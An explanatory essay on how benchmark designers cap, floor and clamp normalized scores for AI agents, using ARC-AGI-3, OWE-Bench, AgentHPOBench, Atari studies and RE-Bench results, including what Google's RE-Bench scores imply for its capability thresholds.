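The paper uses the example of an exploit to justify having a cap. Suppose the human needs 20 actions for a level and an AI finds a trick that finishes it in two. The ratio is 10, and squaring it gives a level score of 10,000%, which would outweigh every other level in the game.

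ARC Prize raised the cap on ARC-AGI-3 level scores from 100% to 115% to reduce the downward bias of capped averages. At launch, level scores stopped at 100%, as The Decoder reported, and the human figure came from the second-best of ten players. ARC Prize then received nearly a million scorecards for the public games. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes players who beat the human figure by a wide margin on every level but one and still scored below 100% overall, because the cap kept their strong levels from offsetting the weak one. In the same update that raised the cap, ARC Prize began taking the human figure from the median player instead of the second-best.

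The extra 15% can offset a worse result on an early level than on a late one, because later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. A player with 115% on the first four levels needs only 70% on the last to reach 100% overall, which allows about 20% more actions than the human on that level. A player with 115% on the last four can be as slow on the first level as the rules allow, provided they finish it. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* nevertheless describes a total of 100% as matching or beating the median human on every level. That was true under the old cap, but under the new one a player can reach 100% despite doing worse than the median human on a level.

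A second cap limits a game's score to the weighted share of levels completed, so a surplus on some levels can't make up for failing others. A player who finishes only the first four of five levels gets at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however fast they were. A game's score also can't exceed 100%, so a surplus in one game can't raise the score of another. The rules therefore handle the agent that scores 6 on one task and 0 on four, while still giving a little credit for beating the human.

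momom2, an online commenter, complains that this scoring prevents the measurement of superhuman performance and comes close to a yes-or-no test of matching the best humans. The first half of the complaint is right. In July 2026 a system called Tycho reached 100.0% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, and a later system that needs half as many actions couldn't score higher. ARC Prize has even released a program that gets 100% on the same games by replaying human play.

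The second half is exaggerated, since an agent gets partial credit for slow solutions and unfinished games, and the comparison is now with the median player. The loss at the top also matters less here because ARC Prize wants to measure the remaining gap between AI and people. A scale that ends near human performance can do that, though it can't show how far an AI has surpassed people once the gap has closed.

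### OWE-Bench: a cap at an estimated ceiling

In OWE-Bench, the engineering test from November 2026, Cole and colleagues put the starting solution at 0 and a ceiling at 1. The ceiling is an estimate of the best result attainable with current technology, not a typical person's or an expert's solution. They clamp scores between 0 and 1.

Capping scores at an estimated performance ceiling makes it possible to distinguish between strong solutions. Suppose engineers estimate that the invented script can't run in less than 50 seconds. The expert's time of 100 seconds then scores 0.8 and the agent's time of 60 seconds scores 0.96, whereas a cap at the expert's result would give both of them 1. However, readers can no longer tell from a score of 0.85 whether the agent beat the expert, unless the designer also publishes the expert's score. The scores also depend on the estimate. With a ceiling of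 30 seconds, the expert would get 0.74 and the agent 0.89.

The ceilings for OWE-Bench's 26 tasks come from five kinds of evidence.

| Source of the ceiling | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 6 | A language model trained by the agent solves every chess puzzle |
| Estimated engineering bound | 6 | Code for a graphics processor closes 95% of the gap to its estimated top speed |
| Best known result plus a margin | 4 | Concrete buildings cost 0.37% less than the best known design |
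| Model or reference solution | 8 | A graphics library needs 6.64 times fewer instructions, according to a cost model |
| Target set by the task's authors | 2 | An aircraft design earns all 100 points in a simulator |

Cole and colleagues say that the resulting scores are not percentages of human capability, and the table shows why. The ceiling for chess is solving every puzzle, which is perfection, while the ceiling for the building is saving another 0.37%, a small improvement on an existing design. Getting halfway to one ceiling may be much harder than getting halfway to another. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test with an average of 54.6%, but that doesn't mean it is about half as capable as a human engineer.

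Some ceilings may also be wrong. For the graphics library, the cost model gives a range of 3.7 to 8.3 times fewer instructions, and the ceiling is 6.64. If the true limit is 3.7, no agent can score 1, and if it is 8.3, the clamp will hide any gain beyond 6.64. Cole and colleagues warn that some ceilings may be out of reach while others may be exceeded.

Few results have come near the ceiling so far, partly because Cole and colleagues rejected any task on which a leading agent averaged two thirds of the way to it in three trial attempts. On the aircraft task, only one of 112 attempts reached the ceiling. As with Atari, the cap will discard more information as agents get better.

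Capping already causes trouble on a few tasks, because the task's own formula contains a cap that agents reach on the provided test cases. One task is to rearrange a program so that it loads fewer pages of memory when it starts, and the reward stops rising once the saving reaches a set target. In one experiment, every attempt by GPT-6.1 Sol reached that target on the provided cases, so the scores were all equal and couldn't be used to pick the best attempt, even though the savings might have differed.

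The task on machine-bearing faults has a similar cap, at a target accuracy, so solutions with perfect scores on its provided data may have differed in accuracy. When Cole and colleagues choose among attempts, they use the task's reward before clamping, because clamping can create false ties. That doesn't help on these two tasks, where the cap is part of the reward itself.

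## How much do these rules change an average and a ranking?

Suppose agent A scores 0.9 on each of five tasks, and agent B scores 2.5, 1.3, 0.7, 0.2 and −1.5. A nearly matches the expert every time. B beats the expert twice, once by a wide margin, but makes one starting solution much worse. A averages 0.90 under every rule because all its scores lie between 0 and 1, but B's average depends heavily on the rule.

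| Rule | A | B | B if its worst score is −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends open | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Floor at 0 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Cap at 1 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Clamp to 0–1 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

B wins only under the floor rule. With no floor or cap, the two agents would tie if B's worst score were −0.2 instead of −1.5, and B would win if it were −0.1. A modest change on one task can therefore decide the ranking.

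The floor adds 0.30 to B's average and the cap subtracts 0.36. A clamp does both, so B's average falls by only 0.06 even though three of its five scores changed. A designer who compared the averages before and after clamping might conclude that the clamp hardly mattered.

The ranking also depends on the value of the cap. With a floor at 0, B stays ahead of A only if the cap is above 2.3. With a cap of 2, A would lead by 0.90 to 0.84.

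### A floor applied to published results

AgentHPOBench, the test of adjusting training settings, shows that a floor can change the ranking of real agents. Huai and colleagues publish an average for each of seven research categories, and many are negative. The right-hand column below gives the overall average after every negative category average is replaced with 0, with each category weighted by its number of tasks.

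| Agent | Published average | Negative categories set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.175 | 0.208 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.148 | 0.204 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.112 | 0.226 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 0.110 | 0.222 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.080 | 0.208 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro leads these five agents in the published results, but GLM-4.7 and Kimi-2.6 overtake it when losses count as 0. Those two and GLM-5.1 gain most because they are the agents that averaged −1 on the graph-learning tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 stay in first and second place, well ahead of the rest. A floor on each task would raise the averages further, because some categories combine gains on one task with losses on another.

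### How a floor turns noise into a gain

A floor also raises the average of an agent that achieves nothing. Suppose an agent's changes make no difference on average, but its scores vary from attempt to attempt in a normal distribution (a bell curve) around 0, with standard deviation s. Half of the attempts score below 0, and the floor turns them into 0. The other half keep their scores, which average s√(2/π), or about 0.8s. The overall average is half of that:

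average with a floor = ½ × s√(2/π) = s/√(2π) ≈ 0.4s

With s = 0.2, the agent appears to achieve 8% of the expert's improvement. A cap lowers the average of an agent exactly as good as the expert to about 1 − 0.4s, or 0.92. A clamp therefore reduces the difference between a useless agent and an expert-level one from 1 to 0.84. If s is 0.5, the two agents average about 0.2 and 0.8.

A standard deviation of 0.2 is modest for tests of this kind. In the US AISI (2024) test of o1, the standard errors over ten attempts imply standard deviations between about 0.18 and 0.46, depending on the task. Those scores had been clamped, which can only narrow the spread. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), a study of how an agent's set-up affects its results, differences between repeated runs accounted for about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts. The confidence intervals for each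 set-up's average were wide even with five runs.

The distortion is largest for agents whose true average is at the limit itself. For a true average m, the average with a floor is

m × Φ(m/s) + s × φ(m/s)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point. With s = 0.2, an agent with a true average of 0.2 gets 0.217, and one with a true average of 0.4 gets 0.402. The floor therefore mostly affects comparisons among weak agents, where it favours erratic ones. An agent with a true average of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets 0.15. One that reliably improves the starting solution by 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05, gets 0.10 and ranks lower.

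Whether this is an error depends on where the variation comes from. If the agent produces better solutions on some attempts than on others, a user who tests each one and discards the bad ones gains 0.08 on average. But if the solutions are all equally good and only the measurements vary, for example because other programs slow the computer during some timings, there is no gain.

### Clipping before or after averaging

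Running more attempts doesn't remove the distortion if the floor is applied to each one. A thousand attempts by the agent with no true gain would still average about 0.08. Averaging the attempts first and then applying the floor distorts the score much less. The average of ten attempts varies about a third as much as a single attempt, so the expected result falls from 0.08 to 0.025.

Whether a floor or cap is applied before or after averaging can change the result a lot, even with two runs. If an agent scores +1 on one run and −1 on the other, a floor of 0 on each run gives an average of 0.5, while a floor on the average gives 0. A floor applied before averaging never gives a lower result than one applied afterwards, and a cap applied before averaging never gives a higher one. The earlier agent with attempts at 0.7 and 1.3 gets 0.85 if each attempt is capped at 1, but 1 if the cap applies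 only to the average.

A third possibility arises with several tasks. Suppose an agent makes two runs on each of three tasks and scores 1 and −1 on the first, 0.8 and 0.4 on the second, and −0.2 and −1 on the third.

| Where the floor applies | Average |
|---|---|
| Each run | 0.37 |
| Each task's average | 0.20 |
| The overall average | 0.00 |

Each version fits a different decision by the user. A floor on each run suits someone who checks every solution and keeps the old one if the new one is worse. A floor on each task's average suits someone who can't check individual solutions but knows the agent's record, and stops using the agent for the kinds of work where it usually does harm. A floor on the overall average suits someone who only decides whether to use the agent at all.

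A published description such as "scores are clamped to 0–1" doesn't show which version the designers used. Chen and colleagues specify that they score each run, average the repeated runs within each task, and then weight all tasks equally, so a task with many runs doesn't count more than one with few.

*1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents improve training scripts for seven machine-learning tasks. It divides the agent's improvement by the baseline's score and sets no minimum or maximum for the result. Without clipping, averaging the five runs on a task before or after this calculation gives the same value.

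### The best of several attempts

Reporting only the best of k attempts lifts a useless agent much more than a floor does. For scores that follow a normal distribution, Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives a formula for the expected value at each rank. For the highest of k attempts, in standard deviations above the mean, it comes to

k × ∫ x Φ(x)^(k−1) φ(x) dx

The integral has to be worked out numerically, and a table from the University of Washington gives 1.766 for k = 16. If only the best of 16 attempts counts, an agent with no true gain and a standard deviation of 0.2 therefore averages 1.766 × 0.2, or about 0.35.

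| Attempts | Average best score | Chance that the best score is below 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1 in 4 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 1 in 16 |
| 8 | 0.28 | 1 in 256 |
| 16 | 0.35 | 1 in 65,536 |

With 16 attempts, a floor hardly ever changes this agent's result. A cap matters more often. Suppose a better agent has a true average of 0.7, again with a standard deviation of 0.2. It beats the expert in about 7% of single attempts, but its best of 16 beats the expert 67% of the time and averages 1.05. With a cap at 1, its best-of-16 score averages 0.98, while that of an agent with a true average of 1, equal to the expert, averages 1.00. Taking the best of 16 and capping it therefore reduces the true difference of 0.3 between these two agents to 0.02.

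Best-of-k scoring also favours agents whose scores vary more between attempts. In the test of o1, two models scored slightly higher than o1 on average, but o1 ranked first when only the best of ten attempts counted.

| Model | Average attempt | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 48.7% | 78.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 48.6% | 72.5% |
| o1 | 47.7% | 81.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 30.0% | 62.1% |
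| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 55.9% |

The standard errors are about 4 to 10 points, so the order of the top three is uncertain in both columns. The increase from one column to the other is much larger than these errors. GPT-4o's best-of-ten score is higher than any model's average attempt, which is a reason to compare scores only when every agent had the same number of attempts.

US AISI acknowledges that its scores are biased upward because it used the same test data to choose the best attempt and to score it. An attempt can score highest partly because it happened to suit those data. Choosing the best attempt on one set of data and scoring it on another would avoid this.

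Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) raise a stronger objection in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, a study of how researchers compare game-playing programs. They object to reporting the best of N runs, which people often defend by saying that a user could also run the program N times and keep the best result. They reply that doing so is a different method from running the program once. A single set of N runs tests that method only once, so a fair test needs several such sets.

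Agarwal and colleagues also describe a case where taking a maximum reversed a ranking. The paper on CURL, an Atari method, had reported the highest of ten evaluations made during training, while the results for DER, an older method, came from the end of training, so CURL appeared to be better. When they scored DER by CURL's procedure, it did far better than CURL, and their own runs strongly suggested that DER was the better method.

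Kampa and colleagues use the mean of five runs for their main comparison because they want to measure typical performance, and they report the best runs in an appendix. This seems sensible, since a reader who can choose among solutions may still want the best-run figure.

### Median, interquartile mean and optimality gap

Designers can also limit the influence of extreme scores by replacing the mean with another summary. The median is the middle score. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. The optimality gap is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, usually 1:

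optimality gap = average of max(0, 1 − score)

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean in place of the median, and the optimality gap as a robust alternative to the mean. The optimality gap measures the average shortfall below 1, so lower is better, and scores above 1 count as a shortfall of zero.

| Summary | A | B, both ends open | B, floor | B, cap | B, clamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
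| Mean | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Optimality gap | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.42 |

A wins on all three alternatives to the mean, whatever happens at the ends of the scale.

**The median** of B's scores is 0.7 under every rule, because clipping doesn't change which score is in the middle. It would still be 0.7 if B's worst score were −100. But the median ignores failures that most users would care about. An agent that scores 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 has a median of 1 and beats A, although it achieves nothing on two of five tasks. Fan adds that researchers can raise a median by tuning their program for the few games whose scores are near the middle.

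**The interquartile mean** of B's scores uses only 0.2, 0.7 and 1.3. A quarter of five scores is 1.25, and common practice is to round down and drop one from each end. According to the documentation of evaluma, a software package for ranking methods by their normalized scores, trimming a quarter from each end is aggressive with fewer than about ten datasets. The agent with two failures would get 0.67, so the failures affect its interquartile mean but not its median. A cap can still change B's interquartile mean because 1.3 is one of the three scores that remain.

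Agarwal and colleagues avoid the problem of small numbers by pooling the runs from all tasks before trimming. With seven tasks and ten runs on each, this would drop the 17 lowest and 17 highest of 70 scores. An agent that made the starting solution much worse in all ten runs on one task would then get the same result as one that made it only slightly worse, provided those ten runs were among the 17 lowest either way. This is useful if the extreme scores come from faulty measurements, but it can hide how much damage an agent does.

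**The optimality gap** is the average shortfall below 1, and using it is equivalent to capping scores at 1. B falls short by 0, 0, 0.3, 0.8 and 2.5, which averages 0.72, so its capped average is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. The gap and the capped average always add up to 1, so they rank agents in the same order. The gap doesn't include a floor, and B's one bad result accounts for 2.5 of its total shortfall of 3.6.

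Agarwal and colleagues recommend using the gap when a score of 1 is the goal and improvement beyond it matters little. For other cases, they suggest plotting the gap for a range of targets, which amounts to trying many caps. A has the smaller gap at every positive target, so moving the cap can't put B ahead unless there is also a floor.

Agarwal and colleagues also suggest estimating how likely one agent is to beat another on a randomly chosen task. A beats B on three of the five tasks, so the estimate is 60%. This comparison needs no floor or cap, but it counts a narrow win as much as a large one.

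### How the choice of summary reordered Atari agents

Agarwal and colleagues applied these summaries to the human-normalized scores of eight programs on 55 Atari games. The programs' ranking depended on the summary, and differed even between the median and the interquartile mean.

The mean depended heavily on single games. Two programs, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, scored above 50 on the game James Bond. Over 55 games, one such score adds more than 0.9 to the mean, almost as much as reaching the human level on every game would. Fan gives the example of Go-Explore, a program that failed at games such as Breakout and Boxing but had a higher mean than Agent57, which beat the human player on all 57 games.

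The optimality gap ranked the programs differently from the median and the interquartile mean. Agarwal and colleagues explain that newer programs had improved on average but seemed to do worse on the games where they still scored below human level. Capping scores gives those games more influence, which made the newer programs look less impressive.

The cap's position can affect how two of the programs, IQN and Rainbow, compare. Agarwal and colleagues plotted the share of runs that scored above each possible value, which they call a performance profile. Rainbow appeared to have more runs above any value below 2, and IQN had more above any value from 2 upwards. If no score is negative, the mean equals the area under this curve, and a cap removes the area to its right. Any cap up to 2 would therefore put Rainbow ahead, while IQN could catch up under a higher cap.

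Some of the reordering is noise. M-IQN's developers had reported a higher median than Rainbow's, but the confidence intervals for the two medians overlapped substantially. To measure how large errors from noise can be, Agarwal and colleagues ran five programs 100 times each on a shorter test with 26 games, then drew small samples from those runs and treated each sample as a separate study. The median needed roughly 50 to 100 runs per game to be reliable, while most studies of this test had used three or five.

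The median also shifted systematically with the number of runs. For a program called SPR, the expected median differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100, while SPR's average lead over its closest rival was only 0.08. The interquartile mean was much steadier. Going from three runs to 100 changed SPR's expected median by 0.05 but its interquartile mean by only 0.006. Researchers still use the interquartile mean, as Blüml and colleagues did in 2025 to summarize their results on altered Atari games.

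### The same runs under different caps

More recently, *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) took published runs from several tests of AI agents and rescored them under different rules. All of these rules have a floor at 0, so the comparison covers only the top of the scale. For each test, the paper sorted the ten best models into groups whose members the scores can't reliably tell apart, so more groups mean a finer ranking.

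| Test | Runs above the reference | Groups with a cap at 1 | Groups with a cap at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench (machine-learning contests) | 10.8% | 3 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (speeding up software) | 36.3% | 5 | 4 |
| ALE-Bench (optimization contests) | 47.8% | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (speeding up algorithms) | 70.6% | 2 | 3 |

The reference differs between tests. It is the median human contestant on ALE-Bench, for example, and a gold medal on MLE-bench. SWE-fficiency compared only seven models.

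Raising the cap helped most on ALE-Bench, where the leading models had passed the reference on nearly every problem. The top ten were indistinguishable with a cap of 1 but formed three groups with a cap of 3, although Dong and colleagues are confident of only two because there were just 40 problems. On MLE-bench, where few runs beat the reference, the higher cap made the top models harder to separate because a few very high scores added noise.

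Removing the cap entirely didn't separate the best models on ALE-Bench either. Dong and colleagues tried the usual normalized score with a floor and no cap on 95 models released since the start of 2026, and the top ten again formed a single group. Contest scores on one problem span four orders of magnitude, and the top two of the 40 problems contributed 79% of the total, so differences on the other 38 barely counted.

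The version that worked best took the logarithm of the ratio between the result and the baseline, then applied the cap at 3. With logarithms, the top 5% of tasks supplied only 11% of the total, even without the cap. The capped version separated the top ten into three groups, and its ranking of all 95 models agreed more closely with the human contest rating than the uncapped normalized score's ranking did (rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.87).

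Once the scores were logarithmic, the exact cap made little difference on ALE-Bench. A cap at 3 affected only 4% of runs, and the groups stayed the same with a cap at 2 or no cap. But on SWE-fficiency, the expert had sped up one program by only 0.1%, and without a cap, that task alone would have supplied a third of the total score.

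## How far have agents gone beyond RE-Bench's reference solutions?

Testers don't cap RE-Bench averages at 1, the expert solutions' score, so the published averages show agents overtaking those solutions. The highest average in the record below rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.27 in February 2026. The 1.27 average excludes two of the seven tasks and uses only the best of 16 attempts on four of the remaining five.

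### The published scores

| Date | Model | Average | Tasks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 7 | Probably the best of many |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.04 or 1.13 | 5 | Mostly best of 16 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Deep Think mode | 1.27 | 5 | Mostly best of 16 |

The 0.61 comes from Epoch AI, which reviewed a survey of 421 people who had forecast AI progress in 2025. If it came from the 128-attempt experiment that Binksmith and colleagues describe, reaching it took 64 hours of agent time per task.

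The median forecaster expected the best average to reach 1.1 by the end of 2025. The survey's organisers put the actual figure at 1.13, based on Gemini 3 Pro, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives the same model 1.04. Neither source explains the difference. Google's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro shows the task scores in a chart but states no average in its text, so the organisers may have had to estimate the scores from the bars. A gap of 0.09 in a five-task average adds up to 0.45 across the tasks, which could come from a single task. On either figure, Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly above the expert reference and close to the median forecast.

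Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 could plausibly have beaten Gemini 3 Pro if someone had tested them. Google has released several newer models since February 2026, including Gemini 4 Argon, whose card in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* is from October 2026. So today's best agents would probably score above 1.27.

Developers also use similar tests and don't always report a normalized score. According to METR (2026), Anthropic's document on its model Opus 5 compares the model's score on each of several AI research tasks with the score a person reached after a set time, such as 8 or 40 hours. The model passes if its score is higher, so a pass shows that the agent beat the human result but not by how much.

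### Google's protocol

Google takes the best of 16 two-hour attempts, sampled from 24 runs, which gives an agent 32 hours per task. Google uses METR's agent software with few changes and leaves out two tasks that need internet access: fine-tuning GPT-2 to answer questions, and building a system that solves programming-contest problems in Rust.

The result depends mostly on a few runs. If Google draws its samples with replacement, as is usual for this method, the best of the 24 runs appears in about 49% of the samples, and one of the three best runs supplies the highest score in 88%. The other 21 could be mediocre or useless without changing the result much.

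Google uses the mean for the Scaling Law Experiment, so the average of 1.27 combines typical performance on that task with nearly the best performance on the other four. An agent that improved its average attempt but not its best ones would score higher only on the Scaling Law Experiment.

Binksmith and colleagues also give 1.27 as the average for the best of eight human attempts of eight hours each. On that comparison, 32 hours of agent time matched the result of 64 hours of human time. The comparison is rough because the human figure probably covers a different set of tasks, but it is fairer than comparing the agent with the median person, who scored 0.66 in a single eight-hour attempt.

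Gemini 3 Pro had a higher average than the Gemini 2.5 models almost entirely because of two tasks. It scored about twice as high as them on the Scaling Law Experiment and Optimize LLM Foundry, but about the same on the other three.

The rise from 1.04 to 1.27 may also have more than one cause. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, which lets the model reason for longer. If Gemini 3 Pro ran without that mode, the gain of 0.23 reflects both a better model and more computing per attempt. On cybersecurity tests, Google found that Gemini 3.1 Pro did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it after accounting for the cost of running the model. The card has no cost-adjusted comparison of the two modes for RE-Bench.

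### Optimize LLM Foundry: from 300 seconds to 47

The clearest example of an agent beating an expert is on Optimize LLM Foundry, where Gemini 3.1 Pro cut a fine-tuning script's runtime from 300 seconds to 47, half the expert's 94. The table shows how the scores for this script and for one twice as fast as Gemini's depend on which quantity is used in the scoring formula.

| Quantity | Score at 47 seconds | Score at 23.5 seconds | Average of the other four tasks |
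|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 1.23 | 1.34 | 1.28 |
| Logarithm of seconds | 1.60 | 2.19 | 1.19 |
| Plain ratio to the reference | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.09 |
| Speed (runs per hour) | 2.46 | 5.37 | 0.97 |

When the score is calculated in seconds, it compares how much time each solution saved. The expert saved 206 seconds and the agent saved 253, which is 1.23 times as much. The expert's script still took 94 seconds to run, so even a script that ran instantly would score no more than 1.46.

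The same result looks much larger when measured by speed. The original script can run 12 times an hour, the expert's 38 times and the agent's 77 times. The expert added 26 runs per hour and the agent added 65, so the agent scores 2.46. This score has no upper limit, and each halving of the runtime raises it by more than the one before.

RE-Bench uses the logarithm of the runtime, so equal speedup ratios count as equal improvements. The expert's solution is 3.2 times as fast as the original, or about 1.67 doublings. The agent's solution is 6.4 times as fast, or 2.67 doublings. Dividing 2.67 by 1.67 gives the score of 1.60. Each further doubling of speed adds 0.60, however fast the script already is.

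The "double" in Google DeepMind's description of this result is correct only for the plain ratio. That ratio isn't a normalized score, because it gives the original script 0.31 instead of 0. An optimized script would have to run in about 29 seconds to score 2 on RE-Bench's logarithmic scale.

The difference also affects what the overall average of 1.27 implies about the other four tasks. An average of 1.27 across five tasks gives a total of 6.35. If Optimize LLM Foundry contributes 1.60, the other four average 1.19, as the last column of the table shows. If it contributes 2, they average only 1.09, and with the speed-based score they fall just below the expert reference. These figures assume that Google's score for the task corresponds to 47 seconds. If 47 seconds was the single best run of 24, the task's score would be a little lower and the average of the others a little higher.

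The best of these measures depends on the purpose. Someone who runs the script once a day cares about the seconds saved, while a company that runs it continuously cares about how many runs fit into an hour. The logarithm makes sense for measuring research skill because improvements to software often multiply. A change that makes a script 10% faster will usually still make it 10% faster after other changes have halved the runtime.

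### How much room is left

A score of 1.27 is more impressive if an agent couldn't score much higher. The table shows how far each of the seven ceilings in Epoch AI's list is above the expert reference. Epoch AI doesn't say which ceiling belongs to which task.

| Estimated ceiling | Room above 1 | Share of all room above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.53 | 1.53 | 27% |
| 2.51 | 1.51 | 26% |
| 1.81 | 0.81 | 14% |
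| 1.80 | 0.80 | 14% |
| 1.48 | 0.48 | 8% |
| 1.36 | 0.36 | 6% |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 4% |

Two of the seven tasks account for about 53% of the possible improvement above the expert's score of 1. An agent that reached the ceiling on these two and matched the expert on the other five would average 1.43, and the reverse would average 1.39. To average 1.5, an agent would therefore have to beat the expert on at least one task in each group.

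The average ceiling for Google's five tasks depends on which two tasks Google left out. If Google left out the two with the most room above the expert reference, the average ceiling is 1.54, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has covered half the distance from the reference to the ceiling. If Google left out the two with the least room, the average ceiling is 2.03, and the model has covered about a quarter of the distance.

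Agents may already have passed one of these estimated ceilings. Three of the seven are below 1.60, the 47-second script's score. If one of those three is for Optimize LLM Foundry, Gemini 3.1 Pro has exceeded it. Some survey participants predicted averages above 1.82 for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI suspects that most of them hadn't considered the limit.

In their timelines forecast for AI 2027, Lifland and Jurkovic treat an average score of 1.5 as saturation, the point at which the test has little left to measure. They predict when agents will reach it by assuming that scores follow an S-shaped curve with an upper bound of 2.0. Critics have objected that this bound is a guess. The bound is higher than the average ceiling of 1.82 for all seven tasks, but Lifland and Jurkovic use only five of them, and the average ceiling for those five could be higher than 1.82.

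To see how much the guess at the upper bound matters, we can fit logistic (S-shaped) curves with different upper bounds through an average score of 0.61 at the end of 2024 and 1.13 a year later.

| Assumed upper bound | Time to rise from 1.13 to 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 1.54 | 22 months |
| 1.82 | 11 months |
| 2.0 | 9 months |
| 3.0 | 7 months |

The exact bound makes little difference as long as it is well above 1.5. Replacing 2.0 with 1.82 delays saturation by about two months, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. But if the true limit is close to 1.5, the curve flattens as it approaches 1.5, and the forecast time to saturation more than doubles. The criticism is stronger for a set of tasks with low ceilings than for RE-Bench as a whole.

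Lifland and Jurkovic left out two tasks for different reasons than Google did, so their forecast and Google's scores may cover different sets of five tasks. A future Google score of 1.5 therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that the forecast had come true.

### Google's reading of a score above 1

Google uses RE-Bench to check whether its models are approaching either of two capability levels that would call for stronger safeguards. A model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. It reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past.

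Google sets an alert threshold below each level, which is supposed to give a warning if a model might reach the level before the next round of tests. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's average remains below the threshold for both levels, but doesn't say what the thresholds are. If they are measured on the same average, they must be above 1.27, so Google doesn't treat matching the expert's solutions as a warning sign.

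Google's wording has become slightly less confident. In November 2025, it described Gemini 3 Pro's score as "substantially below" the alert threshold. Three months later, in the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, it wrote only "beneath". The change may mean nothing, but without a published number, readers can't tell how much of the margin the extra 0.23 used up.

Google argued in the earlier report that RE-Bench covers a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model that does badly on it is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. This is a good argument when scores are low, because a person who can't do the simple parts of a job probably can't do the whole job.

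Once agents beat the expert solutions, their scores no longer rule out that they can do real research, but they don't show that they can, either. Google can still be right that the model is far from automating a research team, but it needs other evidence, such as how agents perform on longer, messier tasks.

The RE-Bench scores also don't account for cost. Google's definition of automation compares the cost of the model with that of a team, but its RE-Bench protocol limits agents by hours, not dollars. A model could average 1.27 whether it cost a tenth as much as an engineer or ten times as much.

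Google's conclusion about acceleration is weaker than its conclusion about automation. In the report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google reasons that a model below the alert threshold for automation isn't yet able to speed up AI progress substantially. But a tool can make researchers faster without replacing any of them. METR lists two surveys in which technical staff estimated that AI had made them about two or four times as productive, though both come with strong warnings about these figures. An agent's solo score on RE-Bench can't measure this kind of help.

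Google's verdict may also be out of date. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) and the accompanying model card, thezvi writes that the safety summary "cannot rule out various thresholds" for the newer model.

### Why real research is harder

Epoch AI calls RE-Bench tasks "clean". The agent gets quick, useful feedback and rarely has to manage several tasks at once. Real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. Epoch AI concludes that a high score doesn't imply that AI can take over AI research.

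Researchers also spend much of their time on the many parts of AI research that, as METR notes, have no fixed numerical goal. Even when a goal exists, measuring progress towards it can be expensive. A company may have to spend millions of dollars on computing before it knows how a change in training affects its largest models. On Optimize LLM Foundry, by contrast, the agent can time its script in minutes and try again.

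The quality of the starting solution may matter most. The starting script in Optimize LLM Foundry was slow enough that an expert made it more than three times as fast and an agent made it more than six times as fast. AI companies have spent years removing such inefficiencies from their most important code. METR warns that agents may do well on textbook problems but improve heavily optimized code only a little.

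In METR's own experiment, by contrast, agents worked on a training program that people had been speeding up for almost two years. The best result, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, was an improvement of about 1.5%. The comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro's sixfold speedup isn't exact, because the models and the problem were different, but the gap is still large.

Scores can also be misleading if a developer has trained its model on the same problem or a very similar one, because the model will do better there than on new problems. In the survey Epoch AI reviewed, some of the more optimistic forecasters expected high scores partly because they thought developers would optimize heavily for tasks like those in RE-Bench.

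### The expenditure horizon

METR's experiment was a trial of a different unit of measurement. Instead of comparing an agent with one expert solution, METR compares it with what people could achieve for the same money. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a person would make the same amount of progress. In symbols, METR defines it as

expenditure horizon = the largest x for which agent's score(x) ≥ human's score(x)

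where x is the amount spent on either. (Strictly, it is the supremum, the smallest number that no such x exceeds.) The definition assumes that agents are better value at small budgets and people at large ones. Agents quickly find the easy improvements and then run out of ideas, while people keep making progress. This is also why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain: the second run mostly finds what the first one found.

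For its trial, METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

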